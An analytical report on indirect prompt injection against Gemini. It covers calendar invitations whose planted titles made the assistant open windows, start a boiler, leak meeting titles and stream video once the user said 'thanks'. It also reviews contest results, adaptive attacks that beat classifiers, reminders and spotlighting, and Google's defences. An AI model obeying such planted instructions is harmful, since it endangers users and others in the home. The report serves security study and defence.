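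The lights are the least well documented of the three. They turn on in the paper's text and "on/off" in its summary table, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair list the outcome on the project's website as turning the light off. Both the paper and the website also print the window's instructions in place of those for the lights. This is almost certainly a copying error, because a command to open a window wouldn't switch a lamp. The instructions that controlled the lights are therefore missing from both places, and the video is the only record of what happened.

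### The fourteen scenarios

The home attacks are three of 14 scenarios, which the researchers sort into five classes by what the planted text gets the assistant to do. They say they recorded videos of all 14, but the body of the paper describes working demonstrations of only 11. They argue for two of the others by extension and rely on Rehberger's earlier memory attack for the last.

| Class | Demonstrations described in the text | Argued by extension or from earlier work | Carrier in the demonstrations |
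|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning (changes Gemini's answers in one conversation) | Abusive speech; spam | Phishing | Event titles |
| Long-term memory poisoning (changes what Gemini remembers) | None | Disinformation | None |
| Tool misuse (turns an agent's own tools against the user) | Deleting or adding calendar events | None | Event titles |
| Automatic agent invocation (starts a different agent) | Opening windows; starting a boiler; switching lights | None | Event titles |
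| Automatic app invocation (opens another app on the phone) | Downloading a file; locating the user; streaming video through Zoom; leaking meeting titles; leaking an email's subject | A worm that spreads by email | Event titles; email subjects for the email leak and for a second version of the Zoom attack |

Most of the scenarios outside the home used the same two steps, a question about the calendar and then an ordinary reply. In the spam demonstration, when the victim thanked Gemini, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link. In the Zoom demonstration, the same reply made the phone join a meeting chosen by the attacker and stream video of the user. Another invitation made the phone open a web page, which started a download and revealed the phone's approximate location through its IP address.

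One attack needed two invitations. The first got Gemini to write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the second got it to open that address after the user said thanks. The attacker's site received the titles of six meetings. The home attack was simpler because it needed one command and didn't have to send data back to the attacker.

The same approach worked with several of Gemini's agents, so the home results probably did not depend on a quirk of Google Home. The three home results are not independent findings, though. The window and boiler invitations use the same route through Gemini and differ mainly in the command they contain, so strong evidence for one is also strong evidence for the other, and a fault in the method would weaken both.

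The app attacks worked only on Android, because they depended on the operating system letting Gemini open other apps. The home attacks did not have this limit, because they needed no other app on the phone, only the connection to Google Home.

### Which carrier delivered which attack

Every home action in the study came from instructions in the title of a calendar event, not in an email or a shared document.

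The paper describes attacks delivered by email as well as by calendar invitation, although Nassi and colleagues state on their website that a simple calendar invitation was behind all of them. The paper's text and summary table both list Google Calendar as the delivery method for the home scenarios, but they differ on whether some of the other attacks used invitations or documents.

An email would probably also have worked for the boiler attack at the time. The researchers started the same Zoom call once from an event title and once from an email's subject line, and the orchestrator receives text from the Gmail and calendar agents in much the same way. But this is an inference from a video call, and the boiler may have had different safeguards.

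### What the videos can establish

The researchers filmed the window and boiler attacks on Google's own service, using the ordinary phone app. Google's statement on the study, which Nassi and colleagues reproduce, calls the techniques "theoretical". That description fits the worm, which the researchers worked out on paper from their email attack, but not the window and boiler attacks. Google took the report seriously enough to speed up its fixes.

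A video of a window opening shows that the attack worked at least once under the test conditions, but not how often it works. Language models can respond differently to the same text, so an attack that works every time and one that works one time in twenty could produce identical videos. The researchers don't report how many times they sent each invitation or how many versions they discarded before one worked. The paper's "very likely" rating for the home attacks averages judgements about factors such as equipment and preparation time, and doesn't include a measured success rate.

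The missing count makes it hard to estimate how many homes were at risk in early 2025, or to tell whether a later version of Gemini is any safer. It matters less to an attacker, because an invitation left on the calendar has more than one chance to work, and even a low success rate could be useful to a burglar.

The researchers also knew what to expect. They asked the question and gave the reply that the attack needed, and an odd entry in a list of meetings would not have stopped them. They report that the calendar agent output the planted title, and that in several of the app attacks Gemini itself output it. A real user might therefore have had a chance to see the strange text before typing "thanks". Some people would stop and look, while others, listening to a voice or skimming a long list, would not. The study did not measure how many would stop, because the researchers were the only participants.

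The researchers list the protections that Google described publicly in June 2025, including its content classifiers, and note that these "were ineffective or weren't deployed" when they ran their tests. The paper doesn't specify which was true of any particular protection. If a classifier was running and missed the titles, the experiment is evidence against classifiers, but if Google hadn't switched it on yet, the experiment isn't evidence either way. The results therefore apply only to Gemini before the fixes.

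### A large contest that included home agents

No sound controlled test from 2025 or 2026 of a home-control assistant's response to text planted in invitations or emails has been found, though one may exist. Such a test would send the text many times under fixed conditions and count the outcomes. The closest large test covered home agents along with many other agents.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with sponsors that included Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* lists smart-home controllers among these agents, along with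 email assistants and shopping bots.

Each scenario began with a prepared conversation in which a user had given the agent a harmless task. The participant could read the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, but could write only in one marked gap in the outside material, such as the body of an email or a product review. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools. For most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and an AI judge found that the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The calendar experiment had no such requirement.

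Dziemian and colleagues found that 4.82% of attempts against tool-using agents succeeded (95% confidence interval 4.68% to 4.96%). The success rate varied widely by model. It was 8.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.6% against Claude Opus 4.5.

The paper doesn't report a separate success rate for the home scenarios. Its example attack strategies include trying to get an agent to open a garage door, so at least some of the targets were physical, but the success rate for those attempts could be well above or below 4.82%.

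These percentages are shares of all attempts, including drafts that participants tested and revised before submitting anything for judging. Participants submitted about 68,000 attacks, and about 13% of them succeeded. The 13% rate is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, since they could practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked best.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation or know which tools are available. The participants did have more information than real attackers usually do, but their skill varied widely, so an average over all 464 of them isn't a limit on what a good attacker can do. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is more informative here. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each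 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four from a pilot round. They beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37.

The contest also differs from the calendar attack in ways that make its rates a poor guide to how often the calendar attack would work. Its agents had only one turn, so nobody could plant an instruction that took effect when the user later said thanks. The organisers also chose harmful actions related to the agent's current task, such as hiding an important email from a user who had asked about urgent messages. Controlling a boiler is less related to reading a calendar, and a model may be more likely to refuse. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters, so that the contest would test the models alone. A home assistant with its filters running should do better than these figures, but the contest didn't measure by how much.

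### What happened when the organisers repeated attacks

A later part of the same study helps with the question the videos leave open. The organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded during the contest, using all 13 models and two additional ones. Many failed the second time, even on the model where they had first worked. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeated attacks worked, and the researchers judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be comparable.

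If the calendar invitations behaved similarly, an attack that the researchers filmed once might have worked again about half the time, or somewhat more often. The comparison is loose because the attacks and models were different, but it suggests that the filmed attacks were not flukes, though they could have failed on the next try.

Of the full set of repeated attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a later model that hadn't been part of the contest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had already worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others must have worked on it too, so most of the improvement appears to be real. Newer models may therefore be harder to steer than the ones the calendar researchers faced, although these were old attacks that nobody had adapted to Gemini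 3 Pro.

### A small test in a staged home

The only test found that dealt entirely with homes is a pilot study that used a different kind of input. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that processes video and audio from a household can tell a real command from something that resembles one, such as speech from a television. Two researchers acted out short scenes in a room with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. The models received each scene with a proposed action, such as turning off a light, and had to decide whether to carry it out, block it or ask the user.

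The study scored 17 clips. The agent should have done nothing in 14 of them and acted in the other three, two with a genuine command and one with a real fall. Depending on the set-up, the models wrongly acted in zero to four of the 14. The worst result came from a model that received automatic transcripts of the sound along with the pictures, apparently because of errors in the transcripts.

The set-ups did worse on the other three clips, which each required an action. One set-up carried out one of the three actions, and the rest carried out none. Every set-up missed the fall. A program that blocked everything would have been right in 82% of cases, the same as the most accurate set-up in the study. The audio-visual model was also unstable, and its decision changed on 16 of the 17 clips when Zhang and colleagues ran it five times.

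The sample is much too small to give a reliable error rate. A model that wrongly acted 19% of the time would make no mistakes in 14 such cases about once in 20 tries. Only three of the clips involved commands from a screen or loudspeaker, and none involved a message from an outsider, so the study's figures can't be used to estimate the risk from a calendar invitation.

Its scoring method would, however, suit a test of a home assistant. An assistant that refused every request to start the boiler would be immune to planted invitations, but its owner would soon stop using it. A useful test would send each invitation many times to an assistant with its normal protections on, mixed with genuine requests from the user. It would report how often the boiler started without a user's request and how often the assistant failed to carry out a genuine request to start it.

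## Why control of physical devices raises the stakes

A success rate measures how often a planted invitation starts a boiler, not how much harm that causes. An assistant that only writes text can do serious damage by misleading people or leaking their secrets. One that operates devices can also injure someone who was never part of the conversation.

### What a command can do in a home

The harm from a smart-home action depends on what people in the house are doing at that moment, which the assistant usually cannot detect. Even a light, which seems the least dangerous of the three devices in the 2025 study, can go out while someone is carrying a baby downstairs, and they may fall. Turning the light back on takes a second but does not undo an injury.

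The person who triggers the attack may not be at home. Someone at work could ask Gemini about the afternoon's meetings and type "thanks", and a window would open in a bedroom where a toddler is playing. Flatmates and overnight guests are exposed too, even if they never connected anything to Google Home and don't use Gemini. A leaked email can also hurt other people if it's about them, but a device can affect anyone in the house.

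If the home is empty, an attack won't hurt anyone straight away, but no one is there to notice it. Nassi and colleagues estimate that someone who is away could take hours or days to discover that the boiler or the lights are on. Leaving those on mostly costs money, but a window left open for that long could let in rain or a burglar.

The four devices below differ in how much harm they could do and how much of it a reverse command would repair.

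| Device | Possible injury | Help to an intruder | If nobody is home | What remains after reversing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A fall in the dark | Little | Wasted electricity | Any injury |
| Boiler | Scalding, or cold if the attacker turns the heating off | None | Wasted energy until someone notices | The bill and any injury |
| Window | A fall, especially for a child | A way in, if the window is within reach | Hours of exposure to weather and intruders | Theft, water damage, photographs taken from outside |
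| Lock | Mostly from whoever comes in | A way in through the door | An unlocked door for as long as the owner is away | Theft or assault |

A boiler normally has its own thermostat and safety cut-out that work no matter who turns it on, so an unwanted start is more likely to waste energy than to scald anyone. Turning the heating off during a freezing week could be worse, particularly for an elderly person living alone, but the researchers only demonstrated turning the boiler on.

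Door locks belong in the comparison because older voice assistants unlocked doors for attackers. Gemini's phone app won't unlock doors, and the researchers didn't demonstrate an attack on a lock.

Physical attacks aren't automatically worse than digital ones, since nobody can take back a leaked email either. "Invitation Is All You Need" puts opening the windows in the same top risk category as stealing someone's email, and it rates starting the boiler the same as making Gemini read out abuse.

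### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each threat's impact and likelihood, then used a grid to convert the two ratings into a risk level.

Impact has four factors: safety, privacy, financial loss and disruption to the user's daily life (the "operational" factor). Each is rated negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. For example, a financial loss under $100 is minor, and one over $10,000 is critical. The overall impact is the worst of the four ratings, so an attack that costs the victim no money can still be critical because of the harm to their privacy.

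| Action | Safety | Privacy | Financial | Operational | Overall impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Severe | Critical | Negligible | Minor | Critical | Critical |
| Starting the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | Minor | Minor | Moderate | High |
| Switching lights | Moderate | Negligible | Minor | Minor | Moderate | High |

Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The home attacks score 3 for equipment because a laptop is enough, and 2 for expertise because the attacker needs roughly a computing degree. The attacker can attack at any time, which scores 3, and needs to know only the victim's email address, which scores 2. Preparation takes less than a day, which scores 3. The victim has to ask about upcoming meetings, which scores 2 because the researchers consider it a frequent request.

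The total is 15, and dividing by six gives 2.5, which is in the "very likely" range of 2.4 to 3. In the grid, a very likely threat is a high risk if its impact is moderate, a very high risk if its impact is severe, and a critical risk if its impact is critical.

The home attacks only just reach the top likelihood band. If any one of the six scores were a point lower, the average would fall to about 2.33, which is only "likely". The windows would then drop from critical to very high. The boiler and the lights would stay at high even if the six scores, which total 15, fell by four points in all.

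The score could reasonably be at least one point lower. The researchers assign a 1 when the attack relies on an infrequent request from the victim, and they have no figures on how often people ask Gemini about their calendars.

In Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, contends that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had also delivered some of the 14 attacks through an email subject or a document title. That is a fair answer for the study as a whole but not for the home attacks, which all arrived as event titles. If Wen is right about the default, a stranger would need more than the target's email address to control the boiler.

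Averaging is also an odd way to combine conditions that must all hold. In the phishing scenario, user interaction scores 0 because the victim must hand over personal details, but the average is still about 2.17, which the method rates as "likely". The method also has no factor for whether the victim owns the target device or has connected it to Gemini, although an attacker can't open motorised windows in a home that has none.

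"Very likely" therefore describes how easy the attack is to prepare and send, not how often it works or how many households will receive it. Brodt and colleagues note that the Zoom attack isn't guaranteed to activate even when the user asks about the calendar.

### Why the windows came out on top

Opening the windows was rated a critical risk because of privacy, since someone could photograph the user at home without consent. Its safety rating was severe because of the risk of burglary, and on safety alone it would have been a very high risk.

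The privacy rating for opening a window looks too high. Nassi and colleagues reserve "critical" for attacks that steal sensitive data or record the user in real time. The Zoom attack records the user, but opening a window leads to a recording only if someone outside has a camera. The burglary risk also depends on another person turning up, but the definition of a severe safety impact explicitly allows for results beyond the direct outcome, and the privacy definition doesn't.

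It is also unclear whether the windows opened or only their shutters. The paper describes windows opening, but Wired describes the same demonstration as smart shutters rolling up over four living-room and kitchen windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. If only the shutters moved, a burglar would still have to get through the glass and a child couldn't fall out. People outside could see in, though, so the privacy argument would be stronger than the safety one. The result might also apply to more homes, because motorised shutters are probably more common than motorised windows.

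Another weakness of the safety ratings is that their definitions use the demonstrated attacks as examples. The researchers list a boiler starting and lights going off as moderate safety impacts and a window opening as a severe one, so these attacks got their ratings by definition. The ratings may well be reasonable, but the method isn't independent evidence for them. A different team might have rated the lights as minor, at least in a home where nobody uses the stairs in the dark.

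The method probably understates the danger in one respect. It measures impact only on the user of the assistant, whom the researchers define as a private individual with a Gmail account who uses Gemini for daily tasks. It leaves out other people in the home, such as a toddler or a flatmate. This matters less for a stolen email, because the account holder is usually the main victim. But an attack on a device in a shared home may endanger everyone except the account holder, who could be at the office.

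This omission is a little surprising because the standard comes from car security, and a hijacked car endangers passengers and pedestrians as well as its driver. The researchers define a critical safety impact as one that could threaten the user's life, and their example is someone taking over a car while the user is driving it. No home device in the study reached that level. An unlocked front door would presumably rate as severe, like the window, since the harm again depends on who comes in.

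### The 73% figure

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. But they list four critical risks, two very high and four high, which is 10 of 14, or 71%.

Their summary table probably explains the difference. It has 15 entries because it lists the Zoom attack twice, once delivered by calendar and once by email. Both versions are rated critical, so 11 of the 15 entries (73%) are rated high or above. The abstract of Nassi and colleagues' talk at the 2025 CODE BLUE conference fits this explanation, since it gives the same percentage for "15 real-world exploits". The paper doesn't explain the calculation.

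A more awkward error in the table is that downloading a file has a moderate safety rating but only a minor overall impact, when the worst rating should set the overall impact. Applying that rule would make the download a high risk and raise the share to 11 of 14, or 12 of 15.

None of this matters much, because the percentage describes only the attacks that three researchers chose to analyse, rated on a scale they had adapted themselves. Adding ten more ways of sending spam would have lowered the figure without any change to the assistant. The ratings for individual devices are more useful because a reader can check the reasons for each one.

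### Earlier attacks through voice assistants

According to Wired, the researchers believe they were the first to cause physical consequences by hacking a generative AI system, meaning one that produces new text or other content. The claim depends heavily on the restriction to generative AI, because older voice assistants, which matched spoken commands to a fixed set of actions, had been operating household devices for unauthorised people since at least 2016.

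That March, NPR's *Listen Up* (2016) reported that an earlier NPR story about Amazon's Echo speaker had set off listeners' speakers at home. One listener, Roy Hagar, wrote in to say that the story had prompted Alexa, the Echo's assistant, to reset his thermostat to 70 degrees Fahrenheit. This was an accident, known only from his letter, and 70 degrees is a comfortable temperature. Still, a stranger on the radio who didn't know about Hagar's home had changed its heating.

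A year later an advertiser did it deliberately. Kell (2017), in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, described a commercial in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper. Phones and speakers responded by listing the burger's ingredients. The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* called the commercial probably the first advert designed to trigger such devices. It caused no physical action, so this case shows only that a broadcaster could command assistants in many homes at once.

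Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Light Commands* that the microphones in smart speakers respond to light of varying brightness as if it were sound, which let them give a speaker silent commands by aiming a laser at it. In one test, from a bell tower, they controlled a Google Home speaker 75 metres away through a closed double-glazed window, using a laser no more powerful than an ordinary laser pointer.

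The researchers then looked at what an attacker could do with such commands. A smart lock made by August required a PIN to open the door by voice but didn't limit wrong guesses, so the researchers' program eventually guessed the PIN and unlocked it. Garage doors often needed no PIN. At 25 metres, near the limit of the laser's range for that model, a Google Home Mini recognised the command to open a garage door in all ten attempts. The researchers also unlocked a Tesla and a Ford through linked accounts and started the Ford's engine, though they couldn't drive either car away.

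The researchers told the manufacturers about the weaknesses before publishing in November 2019, so they may have been fixed long ago. But the researchers had opened a locked front door, which is more dangerous than any of the three home actions in the calendar study.

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) controlled Echo speakers without a laser by making them obey commands in the audio they were playing. In one author's house, the speaker turned off the lights in 14 of 15 attempts. The researchers listed unlocking the front door, starting a microwave and turning the heating up very high as threats to physical safety, but the only household devices they tested were lights. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity.

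The attack had practical limits. Anyone in the room could hear the commands. To connect to the speaker by Bluetooth, the attacker needed brief access to the home and then had to stay nearby. The other route was to persuade the user to play a malicious radio station. This worked from anywhere and could reach several speakers at once, so remote control of a stranger's home wasn't new in 2025 either.

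Unlike the older attacks, the calendar attack enters through text that the assistant reads for its user, so the attacker needs no sound in the room, line of sight or malicious radio station. It also defeats the protections that Esposito and colleagues suggested against the older attacks, in which a smart speaker checks whether a command comes from a live person rather than a loudspeaker, or from someone whose voice it recognizes. In the calendar attack, the owner says "thank you" in their own voice, which would pass both checks.

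The claim to be first seems fair for home assistants if it is limited to generative AI. It is much weaker for assistants in general. Its wording also covers robots and vehicles controlled by language models, and we can't tell from the history of smart speakers whether an earlier case involved one of those.

### How worried a household should be

There are good reasons for only modest concern. Nassi and colleagues rate the operational impact of all three home attacks as minor because the user can easily reverse them. A resident who hears the shutters roll up can roll them down again, and nobody was hurt in any of the demonstrations. Each of the serious consequences also depends on another circumstance, such as a burglar outside or a person on the stairs.

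A burglar would also gain less than the scenario suggests. He would have to find a victim who uses Gemini, has connected a suitable window and will ask about the calendar at a convenient time, and then be standing outside when the window opens. Forcing the window would usually be simpler. A criminal with a working injection would more likely use it to steal email, which can be done remotely.

Google's Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the vulnerabilities in the study, and that real-world prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* repeated the phrase, but it drew on Wired's article and so isn't an independent source.

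Google can examine activity on its own service, so it is probably better placed than anyone else to make such a statement, but it also had an interest in reassuring customers. Wired's article includes no numbers to support the claim and no account of how Google checked it. The remark about rarity concerned prompt injection in general, so it is weak evidence about attacks on homes. Both statements date from August 2025 and don't cover later attacks, and Google has since been putting Gemini on speakers in more homes.

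Attacks on a home might also be hard to count. In the Alexa study, Esposito and colleagues visited three households and let people talk to a speaker that was secretly running the researchers' malicious program. Everyone noticed that it was slow and sometimes gave wrong answers, but they all blamed a bug. Only one person restarted it, and the others kept using it until the experiment ended. Someone whose boiler starts for no apparent reason will probably blame the boiler or the app before suspecting a calendar event, and might never report it to anyone who could recognise it as an attack.

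The reassuring arguments also depend on the attacker wanting money. A former partner who wants to frighten someone doesn't need to wait outside. The victim can turn the lights back on, but the former partner can turn them off again the next evening. Heating that comes on at night or shutters that open while the victim is undressing could be very distressing even if nothing is damaged. The researchers' safety scale covers effects on mental health, but they rated the home attacks only for burglary and changes to the physical environment.

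Rehberger, whose earlier work had shown the delayed technique, accepted in Wired that the attacks might take a hacker some effort, but thought few people would want a spammer's email to turn on their heating or open a window. His view seems to fit the evidence from 2025. People whose only connected devices were a few lamps had little to fear, even if the attacks worked every time. People living in a ground-floor flat with motorised windows had more reason to worry, as did anyone being harassed by someone who knew their email address.

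## Google's response and its filters for planted instructions

Google learned of the calendar attacks on 22 February 2025, when Nassi and colleagues sent a report and videos to its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. They also contacted a few Google employees and asked them to escalate the report. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes before publication, and the researchers agreed. They met with Google online on 6 March.

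On 13 June 2025 Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, an account of its protections for Gemini. In it, Google thanked the three researchers by name but didn't describe their attacks. On 26 June Google asked them to include a statement in their paper. They presented the work publicly in August, the same month Wired reported on the smart-home attacks.

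### The word "theoretical"

Google's description of the techniques as "theoretical" doesn't fit the filmed window and boiler attacks, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the company's statement. In the full version, which Nassi and colleagues print as an appendix, Google credits them with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google put several teams on the problem, an effort the shorter version calls "high-priority", and tested its defences by rerunning the researchers' own prompts with many variations.

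Google may have used "theoretical" to mean that no criminal was known to have carried out the attacks, which is roughly what Andy Wen told Wired in August. That would be a reasonable point about how common the attacks were, but "theoretical" is the wrong word for it. The urgency of Google's response is better evidence of how seriously the company took the risk.

Google said its tests confirmed that the defences were robust against the reported attacks. It didn't say how many prompts it ran or how many still worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the boiler attack failed every time or only most of the time.

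Some of Google's protections limit what Gemini can do after it reads planted text, for example by requiring user confirmation. Three others are meant to stop the text from having any effect. Content classifiers look for malicious instructions, reminders tell the model to ignore them, and training on past attacks makes the model less likely to follow them.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

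The simplest way to test such a defence is a static test, which runs a fixed list of known attacks against it. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and keeps revising the text. Adaptive tests are more realistic for Gemini because attackers can practise on their own accounts.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran both kinds of test for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In the conversations they generated, a user mentioned a private detail, such as a passport number, then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation containing planted instructions to send that detail to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini called the right function with the right detail.

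Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* outlines three automated methods that wrote the planted text. In Actor-Critic, a model proposes wordings and revises them according to how likely Gemini is to comply. Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens that raise the chance of success. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also searches for wordings in ordinary language, but it needs only Gemini's output.

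Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, using 12 combinations of private detail, planted-text format and abused function. In every combination, at least one attack method produced a text that worked in more than 70% of 500 new conversations. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

These tests used the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, and the attacks stole data within a single turn. None of them operated a device or waited for the user to say thanks. A boiler command might be easier for an attacker in one respect, because its wording is fixed and the model doesn't have to find and copy a detail the attacker has never seen.

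The researchers then tested eight experimental defences on Gemini 2.0, using a calendar invitation designed to steal a passport number. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attack methods.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks written without the defence in place | Attacks written against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes such attacks, with examples, before the retrieved content | 67.6% | 98.4% |
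| Spotlighting | Puts markers throughout the content and tells the model not to trust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the content | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the content, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that is statistically unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
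| Retrieved data classifier | Has a separate model examine the content and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has a separate model compare the response with the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

An attacker can use either kind of text, so the higher figure in each row is the one that matters. Adapting to the perplexity filter and the retrieved data classifier made the attacks less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that this happened only because the defences gave the automated search poor feedback, since texts written without the defences in place still got past them.

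In a second study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a wider range of defences, 12 published methods for preventing prompt injection and jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the prompt-injection tests they used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent calls tools. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who would probably put in more effort than a former flatmate would.

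The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the human result doesn't measure how often a typical participant did.

### Content classifiers

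Google's classifiers are separate machine-learning models that look for malicious instructions in the emails, files and other content Gemini retrieves for a user. If all of the content appears malicious, Google blocks the response. If only part of it does, Gemini answers from the rest, and if none does, the response goes through unchanged. Google says on a help page that Gemini in Workspace also warns the user about the risk. A user who asks about the week's meetings might therefore get a list without the planted one, along with a warning.

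A classifier can miss an attack, in which case the planted text enters Gemini's context. It can also flag something harmless, and then the user's dentist appointment might be missing from Gemini's answer. Making the classifier stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers of this kind with an automated search, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One of the three was Model Armor, a Google Cloud product, tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Model Armor may differ from the classifiers in the Gemini app, so the result is only indirect evidence about the app. The search also had an advantage over someone practising on a Gemini account, because it received the classifier's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

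Many of the texts that got through looked harmless. One resembled a routine company policy about rescheduling meetings. A classifier strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine messages. The same problem would arise in a home. "Please put the heating on before Grandma arrives" is an ordinary request for a husband to write in a calendar invitation, and a classifier can't determine from the words alone whether the household wants Gemini to do it.

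False alarms were a serious problem in an early DeepMind trial. Shi and colleagues tested a retrieved data classifier with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it flagged 82.1% of cases where the email was ordinary spam with no planted instructions. It flagged between 63.6% and 89% of real attacks, depending on the attack method, and two of the three methods triggered it less often than spam did. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the false-alarm rate was 31.1%. The researchers think the classifier did so badly because it had earlier been trained to detect content that breaks safety rules, which spam often resembles. Google's current classifiers may be much better, but its June 2025 account gives no error rates for them. The only percentage in that account is Google's claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which is a different task.

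Miggo's calendar invitation got past a detection model in Google's product in January 2026, seven months after Google described its classifiers.

Nassi and colleagues recommend adding simple rules that don't depend on machine learning. One would check for the @ sign, which they say a prompt must include to call one of Gemini's agents. Rewording the rest of the prompt wouldn't get it past this rule. But every email address also contains the sign, so the rule would need exceptions to work on real invitations.

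The most successful defence in DeepMind's tests, the user instruction classifier, takes only the user's request and Gemini's proposed response as input, and checks whether the response plausibly follows from the request. Because the retrieved content is excluded, the attacker can't address the classifier directly. This seems well suited to the smart-home attack, because a request to open the window is an unlikely response to "thanks". However, Shi and colleagues warn that their classifiers may be overfitted to a simple test with one turn and one extra function call. In a longer conversation, the classifier would also have to recognise when a short reply such as "yes" authorises an action. Google didn't list this check among the defences it described in June.

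### Reminders around the content

Google surrounds the retrieved content with instructions reminding the model to do what the user asked and ignore any hostile instructions in the content. It calls this technique "security thought reinforcement". If the reminder works, the model responds as it would have without the planted text. Google also adds a further reasoning step that can still block the response.

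A reminder, like the markers around a meeting title, is just more text in the model's context, and an attacker can write instructions that seem compatible with it.

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the researchers' adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The adaptive attacks often presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the request doesn't help much when the model treats the harmful action as part of that task.

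Results for reminders also varied between versions of Gemini. In an email test with an early Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues found that Spotlighting reduced each attack's success rate to 3% or less. It did much worse in a test with Gemini 2.0 and a calendar invitation, even against attacks that weren't adapted to it. The tasks differed, so the change of model may not fully explain the gap, but the researchers recommend testing defences again on every new version.

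The Warning was the only reminder that consistently worked well. Shi and colleagues attribute its success largely to its position after the retrieved content, since a similar explanation placed before the content hardly helped. They also admit it would be awkward in a real product, because it tells the model not to reveal private information, and a user may want Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent.

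A warning against operating devices would have the same drawback, because people connect Gemini to their homes so they can operate devices. The warning might also come too early, because the invitation attack operates the device in a later turn, when there is no new content to put a reminder around. Google gave no success rate for its own reminders and didn't say whether it repeats them in later turns.

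### Training the model on attacks

Training changes the model itself, unlike the other two defences. Google DeepMind calls this model hardening. The training data consists of conversations that contain planted instructions, each paired with the response Gemini should have given. This makes Gemini more likely to do what the user asked and ignore the planted instructions.

Shi and colleagues built this data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps. They generated varied conversations involving many tools and private details, then used their automated methods to produce thousands of planted texts that misled the model. Finally, they reran those cases with the Warning switched on and kept the responses in which Gemini did only what the user had asked. They included the email function in the training data but held back the calendar function to see whether the training would carry over to it.

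The table compares the two models under attacks that try to steal a passport number, with no other defence in place. Both are Flash versions, and the attacks were adapted to each model.

| Planted text arrives in | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
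| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, but the figure is the average fall in percentage points. Most of it comes from Beam Search, whose attacks end in strings of random tokens. The average fall was about 29 points for the two methods that use ordinary language. Those methods are probably a better guide to calendar invitations, which a person can write in plain words, and the more effective one still worked almost every time against a calendar event.

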